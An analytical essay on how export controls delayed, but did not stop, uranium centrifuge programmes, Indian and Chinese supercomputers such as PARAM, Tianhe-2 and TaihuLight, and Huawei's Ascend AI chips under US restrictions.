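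Kemp concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters control. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several of the others could have done the same. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with very modest technical resources.

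The technology had also become cheap. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp's article contrasts a centrifuge plant with an earlier American enrichment plant that used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. He estimated that by 2014 a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. His estimate assumes a competent programme, and no country in this section is known to have built one so cheaply. But if he is even roughly right, the cost of equipment stopped being a serious barrier long ago.

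Union Carbide had told American officials something similar decades earlier, in a study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the company found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, but would need help from a more experienced one to do so quickly.

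The weak point in Kemp's evidence is that most of the countries that developed centrifuges on their own were not under embargo. They included Italy and Sweden, which had good engineers and could buy ordinary machine tools from anyone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the same history, concludes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and so depended on buying abroad. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a study of smuggling cases, likewise found that states seeking enriched uranium generally needed more foreign help than those seeking plutonium.

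Kemp could reply that the four never properly tried. A government that is in a hurry and has little faith in its own engineers will buy if it can find a seller, but the purchase doesn't show that its engineers would have failed. Montgomery describes the buyers as looking for a short cut because they doubted what their own industries could do. We don't know whether Pakistan or Iran would have succeeded on their own if Khan had stayed in the Netherlands.

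### What the controls still achieved

Kemp does not want to abolish export controls, and he disagrees with his critics less than the title of his article suggests. Jenkins reports two benefits of controls that Kemp accepts. A state that cannot import centrifuges has to spend time developing its own and finding its own mistakes, and it may have to settle for less productive machines. Nextgov mentions a third benefit, that controls help block ways of making a bomb that don't involve centrifuges.

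Iran's experience supports both points that Jenkins reports. It spent many years on a machine that delivered less than half its intended output, and Voûte and Lincy believe that trade restrictions held back its more powerful models. Nobody has reliably estimated how many years of delay the embargo caused. For the Soviet mainframes, dated records of Moscow's slow decisions at least allowed a rough upper limit, but in Iran the embargo, the bad design, the suspensions and the sabotage overlapped for most of the period.

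Montgomery goes further than Kemp's other readers and calls the spread of centrifuge designs a success for nonproliferation. He argues that Khan's customers chose a difficult machine, struggled to build it and exposed themselves by ordering the same recognisable parts. This argument is convincing for Libya but less so for Pakistan, which got its bomb, and North Korea, where centrifuges have probably enlarged the arsenal.

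His argument also depends on the export controls. If Iran could have ordered whatever it liked from the best European suppliers and had their engineers install it, Khan's poor drawings would have mattered much less. The controls pushed buyers towards a bad seller, and intelligence services then identified the buyers by watching that seller. This benefit is easy to overlook when one counts only the goods that got through.

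Kemp argues that politics is now the main limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. When MIT News pointed out that many countries with centrifuges had never built weapons, he replied that most seemed content to have the option. Jenkins points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which all but a handful of states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By his count in 2014, only nine members were known or suspected to have broken that promise with secret work, and seven of them had stopped well short of a bomb. If most countries have been able to build centrifuges since the 1980s, a lack of technology can't explain why so few have nuclear weapons.

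### Fixed and moving goals

Nextgov quotes Kemp as saying that the technologies needed for a nuclear weapon have "remained static". A country that trails the leader by L years can do in year T + L what the leader first did in year T. Suppose an embargo adds x years to that lag. If the goal is fixed, as Kemp suggests it is for nuclear weapons, the country reaches it x years later than it otherwise would have, and the embargo can no longer prevent it. If the goal keeps moving, the country stays L + x years behind for as long as both sides keep improving at the same pace.

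A hypothetical country is 30 years behind the leader in manufacturing, and an embargo would add five years to that gap. The country could match a 1965 machine in 1995 without the embargo and in 2000 with it. After 2000, the embargo would no longer affect its ability to build that machine. But if the country were competing to have the best machine of the day, the embargo would still leave it five years further behind in 2025.

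Enrichment involves both kinds of goal. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco's partners started with centrifuges that delivered one SWU a year or less, and by 2004 had machines that delivered nearly 100. The IR-6, the best model Iran had in large numbers two decades later, delivered six to ten. Iran could not have competed as a seller of reactor fuel with these machines, but it could still produce 60 per cent uranium, because the work required had not increased and enough slow machines can do the same job as a fast one. Roughly eight to twelve IR-1s do the work of one IR-6.

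Many weak machines can replace a few good ones in this way only because the work divides easily among them. Rocket engines are different, since ten weak ones may not lift a satellite that needs one strong one. Satellites also grew heavier while India was developing its engine. When the engine finally flew in 2014, the rocket could carry satellites of about two tonnes to high orbit, but many commercial satellites by then weighed more than twice as much. India kept paying a European company to launch its heaviest satellites.

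Even the bomb-maker's goal shifts somewhat, because other governments react. Iran had to enrich uranium without provoking an attack, or in a place where an attack would fail, and that became harder as intelligence and bombs improved. A hall full of slow centrifuges is large and hard to hide. Voûte and Lincy calculated that the IR-2m could do the work of the IR-1 in about a fifth of the space, and they worried about the newer models mainly because a secret plant could be so much smaller. Controls that only reduced the quality of Iran's machines could therefore still matter after Iran had learned to enrich uranium, because they kept it dependent for longer on big plants at known sites. Israel and the United States bombed those plants in June 2025.

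## Supercomputers India and China built after refusals

The United States limited India's and China's access to supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, because it feared the machines would help design nuclear weapons and missiles. Both countries got around the limits by dividing calculations among many slower machines. This works for some calculations, just as it does for enriching uranium.

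### The Cray India bought and the one it lost

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers needed more than 150. American officials worried that India would use it for weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. They wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India rejected as an infringement of its sovereignty. Negotiators agreed on softer safeguards in December 1986. In a March 1987 letter published by the National Security Archive, President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that these were a satisfactory basis for the sale.

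India asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but in October 1987 it accepted the one-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The machine went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it remained under direct American security until 1994. The safeguards seem to have worked, since Indian newspapers complained in 1992 that scientists had been refused use of the Cray for combat aircraft and missile calculations.

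Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in about 1990, but the American and Indian governments spent two years arguing over safeguards. Washington proposed stationing Cray employees at the institute, and India refused, according to *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993). India gave up on the deal in December 1992. Three months later the computer was still in Cray's factory, according to a Washington Post article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). Nobody else wanted 11-year-old technology, so Cray's engineers were using it to test spare parts.

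### What C-DAC built

The usual account is that Washington refused to sell India a supercomputer, so India built one. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019) gives this account. Kuvelkar is a senior director at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which the Indian government set up in 1988 to build the machine.

India decided on the project in 1987, the year Washington approved the first Cray, and C-DAC delivered its computer more than a year before the Bangalore deal collapsed. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, says the main motives were delays in getting the first Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could do the job themselves. A slow sale with strict conditions was apparently enough to start the programme, even without an outright refusal.

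C-DAC had three years and a budget of 375 million rupees, though Kuvelkar puts the budget at 300 million. Patnaik converts the larger figure to about $12 million, which is probably too low because it matches the exchange rate of the mid-1990s, after the rupee had lost more than half its value. At the 1988 rate, 375 million rupees was worth about $27 million. The programme therefore cost more than either Cray, but it also gave India a team that could build more machines.

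C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 on time in the summer of 1991. It linked 256 transputers, British microprocessors with built-in connections that made them easy to join. C-DAC imported the chips and developed everything else itself. The PARAM 8000 and the next model, the PARAM 8600, together took more than 300 man-years of work and over a million lines of software.

The PARAM 8000 had a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion floating-point operations a second, about five times the peak of a single-processor Cray X-MP. But Patnaik puts the PARAM's speed in real programs at 100 to 200 million operations a second, no higher than the Cray's peak. Crays also fell short of their peak in practice, so the two were probably comparable on problems that suited the PARAM.

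By early 1992 C-DAC had decided that the transputers were too weak. It added Intel's i860, a faster microprocessor, and 16 of the new units matched the working speed of the original 256 transputers. Auerbach reported in 1993 that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. That figure seems to compare the peak speeds of the largest PARAM 8600 and the Cray, so it is weak evidence of how much work either could do.

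### When many weak processors are enough

Part of almost every calculation has to be done in order, because each step needs the result of the last. Suppose a permitted processor runs at a fraction r of the speed of the denied one, and a share s of the work cannot be divided. With N permitted processors, the speed relative to one denied processor is

speed = r / (s + (1 − s)/N).

This is a version of Amdahl's law. One transputer's peak speed was about 2 per cent of the Cray processor's, so r is 0.02.

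| Share of work that cannot be divided | Speed of 256 transputers (one Cray processor = 1) | Speed of 10,000 transputers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 4.1 | 18 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.40 |

If 5 per cent of the work has to be done in order, even 10,000 transputers are slower than one Cray processor, because only a faster processor can speed up that part.

The formula leaves out the time that processors spend waiting for data from one another. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) compared purpose-built parallel computers with clusters of ordinary workstations, whose connections were 10 to 100 times worse. Clusters did well at tracing light rays and processing seismic signals, because each machine could work mostly on its own. The Soviet PS-2000 had suited oil surveys for the same reason. Clusters did badly at weather prediction, where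 neighbouring areas constantly affect each other.

Software was often harder to replace than hardware. Goodman, Levin and colleagues, in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian study, explain that a Russian factory could make and assemble transputer boards without advanced equipment. The main difficulty in building a machine with hundreds of processors was writing software that divided the work and moved data to the right place in time. They thought governments could still control that software but not the transputers, because manufacturers had already made over a million of them.

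Huawei uses the same approach in its clusters of AI chips. It requires more electricity, wiring and programming, because less efficient chips use more power for the same work and data has to travel further.

### How useful was PARAM?

C-DAC's engineers successfully ran simulations of fluids, structures and molecules on the PARAM 8000. Weather forecasting, for which India had wanted a Cray, went less well. *Usability of parallel processing computers in numerical weather prediction* (Sinha and Nanjundiah, 1998) describes a government project that grew out of a meeting in November 1992 and required the builders of India's parallel computers to run the same global forecasting model from the same starting data.

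Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version of the forecasting program, told Martin and Raghuram that it did not give exact results or run reliably, and that it gained too little speed from extra processors. By then Bhasin worked for the company that sold Crays. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the required benchmarks. Both could be right, because a program can pass a test and still be too unreliable for daily forecasts. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which runs much of India's nuclear research, later supplied the forecasting centre with a parallel computer that did produce regular forecasts.

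The atomic centre had been building its own supercomputers because the US government barred the use of Crays for nuclear work. Yet in 1996 the head of its computer division said the centre also wanted a Cray, since some urgent jobs would require changes to the Indian machines. His view is good evidence of their shortcomings, because he had helped develop them and had no obvious reason to disparage them.

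PARAM cost as little as $350,000, and C-DAC had sold 30 by 1996, four of them abroad. A Cray official complained that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American firms. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear exports, thought the policy was vindicated because it had forced India to develop its own machine. He compared selling India a more powerful computer to selling a country an assault rifle because it could already make a pistol.

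In the long run, India's own supercomputers offered foreign suppliers little competition. In Kuvelkar's list of India's fastest computers in 2019, four of the top five were Crays, including the two used for weather and climate research. C-DAC's fastest machine ranked seventh and used Intel processors.

### Did PARAM change American policy?

The United States loosened its controls soon after PARAM appeared. In early 1994 it raised the speed threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second, calculated from the hardware), and it loosened the rules again in 1995. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) reports that in 1996 the American firm DEC shipped a supercomputer to the same Bangalore institute that had failed to get its Cray.

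Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes the changes mainly to American industry. Ordinary workstations now counted as supercomputers, and their makers were losing sales to Taiwanese and South Korean firms. President Clinton had also promised to pay more attention to economic interests. PARAM may have strengthened the industry's case, but little suggests it was decisive. Congress tightened the rules in November 1997 after American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, although India could by then build its own supercomputers.

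### Which computers could still be controlled

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart carried out their 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments, which needed a new threshold. They argued that controls on fast computers made sense only if three conditions held:

- some important military task could not be done properly without such a computer;
- a hostile country had the skill to do that task if it got one;
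- governments could actually keep the computer from that country.

To test the third condition, the researchers looked for the most powerful computer that was already uncontrollable. They considered how easily a buyer could move, resell or upgrade a machine, how many the maker had sold, and whether dealers handled the sales. Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

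In 1994, a Silicon Graphics workstation with two processors cost $128,000, and the full version with 18 cost $1.2 million. A customer could legally buy the smaller model and add processors without the maker knowing. The researchers assumed that such models became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed.

On this basis they put the limit of control at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. A threshold below that limit would burden exporters without stopping anyone.

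They then asked military users for the slowest computer that could do each job. Several tasks, including some work on submarine sensors, needed about 7,000 Mtops, and another group needed around 10,000 or more. Most needed far less, and export controls could no longer restrict the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. This undermined the original reason for keeping Crays from India, although better computers could still help to refine a weapon.

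The method probably overstated what other countries needed, because the users were American. The researchers acknowledged that scientists with poor computers sometimes write more efficient programs. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also found that, except for nuclear weapons, the US government had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers for defence, or how fast the computers would have to be.

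The US government largely followed the study. From 1996 it let American firms sell, without an individual licence, computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in countries such as India and China.

Goodman and colleagues were less encouraging about home-made substitutes. By joining many processors together, Indian, Chinese and Russian engineers had kept up with Western machines that used only a few. By 1995 Western companies were doing the same with better chips, and workstations that anyone could buy had overtaken most of the supercomputers built in the three countries. The researchers thought such projects might still be worthwhile as training, but no longer as a way to save money.

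### The refusal of Intel chips for Tianhe-2

In 1978, China's National University of Defense Technology began work on a counterpart to the Cray-1. Its Galaxy-1 passed state tests in 1983, seven years after the first Cray-1 appeared.

Thirty years later the university had the fastest computer in the world, but it used American chips. Tianhe-2 took first place in the June 2013 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test in which they solve a very large set of equations. It reached 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion operations a second. It had 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, chips that do many similar calculations at once.

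The university planned to raise Tianhe-2's peak speed from 55 to about 100 petaflops with newer Intel chips. The US Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to export them, and in February 2015 it put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The department said it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were being used for "nuclear explosive activities".

The university replaced the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. Each could perform about 2.5 trillion operations a second, more than twice as many as the chip it replaced but fewer than the newer Xeon Phi that Washington had refused. The university had described the design by July 2015, only five months after the listing, so it must have started work earlier. It did not disclose who manufactured the chip.

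The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, entered the TOP500 in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflops. The upgrade was due in about 2015, so it came two to three years late. The refusal probably caused much of that delay, although Intel's new accelerator was not widely available until 2016. Tianhe-2A still depended on more than 35,000 of the older Intel Xeons to manage the work.

### Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2016, before the Tianhe upgrade was ready, another Chinese group took first place with a machine that used no American processors. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, cost about 1.8 billion yuan, or $270 million. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors with 260 cores each, and reached 93 petaflops.

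Work on TaihuLight must have begun before the 2015 refusal, though some commentators took the machine as a reply to it. The 16 months between the refusal and the machine's appearance were too short to develop such a processor and build a computer around it. Its designers had already used an earlier Chinese chip in a supercomputer in 2011. The designers did not say which factory made the SW26010, so it is unclear how far the machine depended on foreign manufacturing.

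TaihuLight did much worse on a second test, HPCG. Linpack lets a processor do many calculations on each number it fetches from memory, but HPCG, like many scientific programs, requires far more fetching. The table compares TaihuLight with the original Tianhe-2, Japan's K computer and America's Summit.

| Machine | Year | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG speed as share of peak | Power (megawatts) |
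|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 2011 | 10.5 | 0.60 | 5.3% | 12.7 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.1% | 17.8 |
| TaihuLight | 2016 | 93.0 | 0.48 | 0.4% | 15.4 |
| Summit | 2018 | 148.6 | 2.93 | 1.5% | 10.1 |

TaihuLight was five years newer than the K computer and almost nine times as fast on Linpack, but it was slower on HPCG, mainly because its memory was slow relative to its processors. A TaihuLight processor could perform about 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, compared with about two for the K computer, so TaihuLight's processors often had to wait for data.

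HPCG is a harsh test, and some programs did much better. Chinese teams won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications, with an atmospheric simulation in 2016 and an earthquake simulation in 2017. These ran at about 6 and 15 per cent of TaihuLight's peak speed. The teams had to redesign their programs around its unusual chip, which most users lacked the resources to do.

Domestic processors also remained rare in China. By Kuvelkar's figures, the country had 227 of the 500 listed supercomputers in November 2019, and 470 of the 500 used Intel processors, so at least 197 of the Chinese machines must have used them.

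### After the listings of 2019 and 2021

In June 2019 the United States added five more Chinese organisations to its Entity List, including Sugon, a leading supercomputer maker, and Hygon, which made processors under licence from the American firm AMD. Hygon kept the design it already had, but AMD did not license it a newer one.

In April 2021 the US government listed seven more organisations, including the designers of the Sunway chips, four national supercomputing centres and Phytium. Phytium designed its own processors but had no factory, so TSMC of Taiwan made them. After the listing, TSMC reportedly stopped taking Phytium's orders.

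The 2021 listing came too late to stop the next Sunway supercomputer, which was already running that year. A Chinese team used it to simulate a quantum computer at 1.2 exaflops, or 1,200 petaflops, and won another Gordon Bell Prize. Frontier became the first American machine to pass one exaflop on the TOP500 in May 2022. The results aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese simulation used less precise arithmetic than Linpack, the TOP500's test, requires.

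Some outside analysts believe that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, made the new Sunway processors, but the builders have not confirmed this or entered the machine in the TOP500. Without official test results or production figures, outsiders cannot say how much the listings delayed later Chinese supercomputers.

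## China's substitutes for denied AI chips

The American listings of 2019 and 2021 applied to particular Chinese organisations. In October 2022 the United States imposed restrictions on the whole country, covering sales of the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, and in October 2023 Washington blocked those too. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. The second Trump administration changed course several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for China, and that summer it let them resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 per cent. By November 2026 it was tightening the rules again,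 to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries.

### Huawei's chips

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, the telecoms company, supplies about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that China makes for itself. The newest of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table compares them with Nvidia's B300.

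| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Data from memory (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | – | $20,000 | $40,000 |

On these figures the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the two chips move the same amount of data per dollar. The comparison is shaky because Epoch AI had to assume Huawei's price. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. If it makes the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects, they would average only $8,000 each, though half of them are the 950PR, which has cheaper memory.

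The 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is at least four years behind. Epoch AI expects the lag to stay at three to four years until 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The speed gap between the two companies' best chips will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly.

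Much of the difference comes from the factories. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, instead prints the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while Nvidia's next chips, made by TSMC, will have 224 million.

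SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Epoch AI gives an example. If 70 per cent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips with the same density of flaws would work. Huawei's previous model, the 910C, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and by the same arithmetic 18 per cent of those would work. The 950 has two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, and 35 per cent of those would work. Huawei probably made the new pieces smaller because it now depends on SMIC, whereas many of the 910C's pieces came from TSMC.

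SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to see whether a change has raised the yield.

### How many it makes

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is built up from the memory Huawei can get:

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
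|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's 5.9 million would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent allowing for the uncertainty. Nvidia supplies most of the world and Huawei mainly supplies China, so this ratio doesn't measure how much computing power the United States and China each have.

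Huawei's chip output has nearly doubled from about 800,000 in 2025, but the total computing power probably grew less. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, and a 950 only 0.5 times.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million pieces of silicon for the whole Ascend line. Each 910C or 950 needs two pieces, so that would be enough for up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's figure. Bloomberg's sources described a 2025 plan, made before the 950PR went into production. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, so Epoch AI's higher figure is more likely to be right.

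For 2025, Bloomberg's sources implied about 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI assumes about 610,000, including some from late 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 805,000 Ascends of all types for 2025, according to The Decoder. That agrees with Epoch AI's total for all types, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because Epoch AI takes some of its other inputs from SemiAnalysis.

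Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Cambricon, the best known, aims to make half a million in 2026. But Tom's Hardware points out that it needs wafers from the same SMIC production lines as Huawei. It also needs HBM.

### Is memory or fabrication the tighter limit?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the bottleneck in China's AI chip production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), identified it as such in September 2025, and Epoch AI agrees. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, which are hard to make and join.

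Huawei copes with its shortage of HBM by saving it for the 950DT and designing the 950PR for reading questions, where slow memory matters less. When a language model reads a question, the chip does a lot of arithmetic but fetches relatively little data. When the model writes the answer, the chip has to fetch much of the model again for every word or part of a word.

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The difference from Nvidia is the product of two ratios, how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

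| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | In computing power per gigabyte | In total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | Nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

By 2028 memory will be less of a problem, and the weakness of each chip will matter nearly as much. The 2026 figure of 0.5 per cent can mislead because it leaves out the 950PR, which uses no HBM but probably uses Chinese memory. Including it would raise the output of Huawei's chips with Chinese memory to about 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

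The forecast assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get 75 per cent of the output at first and 65 per cent in 2028. CXMT may already be behind this schedule. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not said who made the HBM it was shipping. If so, the forecast of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 is probably too high.

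Huawei's dealings with its customers also suggest a shortage of HBM. In early December it presented its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, and asked prospective buyers to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026).

### Connecting more chips

Like the builders of Tianhe-2, Huawei makes up for weak or missing processors by connecting large numbers of the chips it can get. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix had about 1.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system but used 3.9 times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for the same work. China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States does, so it can supply the extra power more easily than most countries could.

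The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and will connect 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips and then joins eight groups. Data travelling between groups shares connections with other traffic and may have to wait.

Whether this matters depends on the model. Many recent models contain hundreds of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer. The chips then exchange huge numbers of very small messages, for which the link's response time matters more than its capacity. Epoch AI thinks such models could suit the SuperPoD well, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how the whole system performs.

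Good software could also keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which AI companies have helped to debug for well over a decade. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips are now helping to debug CANN, so it could improve quickly. But in an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to choose Western chips for training whenever they could get them, for at least the next few years.

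### Stockpiles

Some of Huawei's output uses supplies that it stockpiled before the controls took effect or obtained despite them. In 2024 it got about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers by ordering through another company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis estimated that this gave Huawei more than 2.9 million chip dies, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs if every die worked.

Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, in the last months of 2024, before the new limits applied. Counting 16 gigabytes per stack and assuming that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that the chips Huawei made up to the end of 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in faulty packages. The rest would be enough for about 280,000 910Cs in 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

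This result is very sensitive to Huawei's share. If it was 70 per cent instead of 80, the remaining memory would be enough for only about 150,000 chips.

### Permitted and smuggled chips

Chinese developers made good use of the weakened chips they could buy legally. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 rules. But permission to sell better chips did not restore Nvidia's business in China, because the government discouraged companies from buying them. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected both companies to dominate China's AI server market.

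That share doesn't include smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because the evidence comes mainly from press reports, court cases and sellers' advertisements, and nobody knows what fraction of the trade they cover.

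Nvidia reportedly made $12 billion in deals with a company called Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Members of Congress have asked whether US officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

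Estimates of smuggled HBM are even less certain. Epoch AI assumed that a sharp rise in revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips came from smuggled HBM, then divided the increase by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, but its broader conclusion doesn't depend on this estimate. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply it with in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

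### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers used them to train a model on the data they had brought. American rules allowed much of such rental. Rental is also harder to count than smuggling, because a data centre can serve a Chinese customer one month and an Australian one the next.

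On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to close this route. It requires chip sellers and data centres to find out whether their customers belong, even indirectly, to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Sellers also need new licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department thinks chips are likely to be diverted. The rule took effect on 19 November, but companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

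### Lithography and memory machines

China is trying to build its own version of ASML's most advanced lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype earlier that year. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects China to have such machines only after 2030, and thinks that until then SMIC will be limited to processes roughly equivalent to those TSMC introduced between 2018 and 2020.

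Huawei therefore plans to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It began in 2026 with a partly stacked phone chip, for which it reported 54 per cent more transistors in the same area and 41 per cent lower power use. An AI chip is much harder to stack. Both layers have to work, so in the example above about half of all two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of two-layer AI chips of 800 square millimetres. A stacked AI chip would also be harder to cool, because AI chips use hundreds of watts and phone chips use about 10.

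Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028. Huawei probably chose this method partly because the United States does not control most of the machines that join the layers together. But it does control some of the machines needed to raise yields and to add a third layer.

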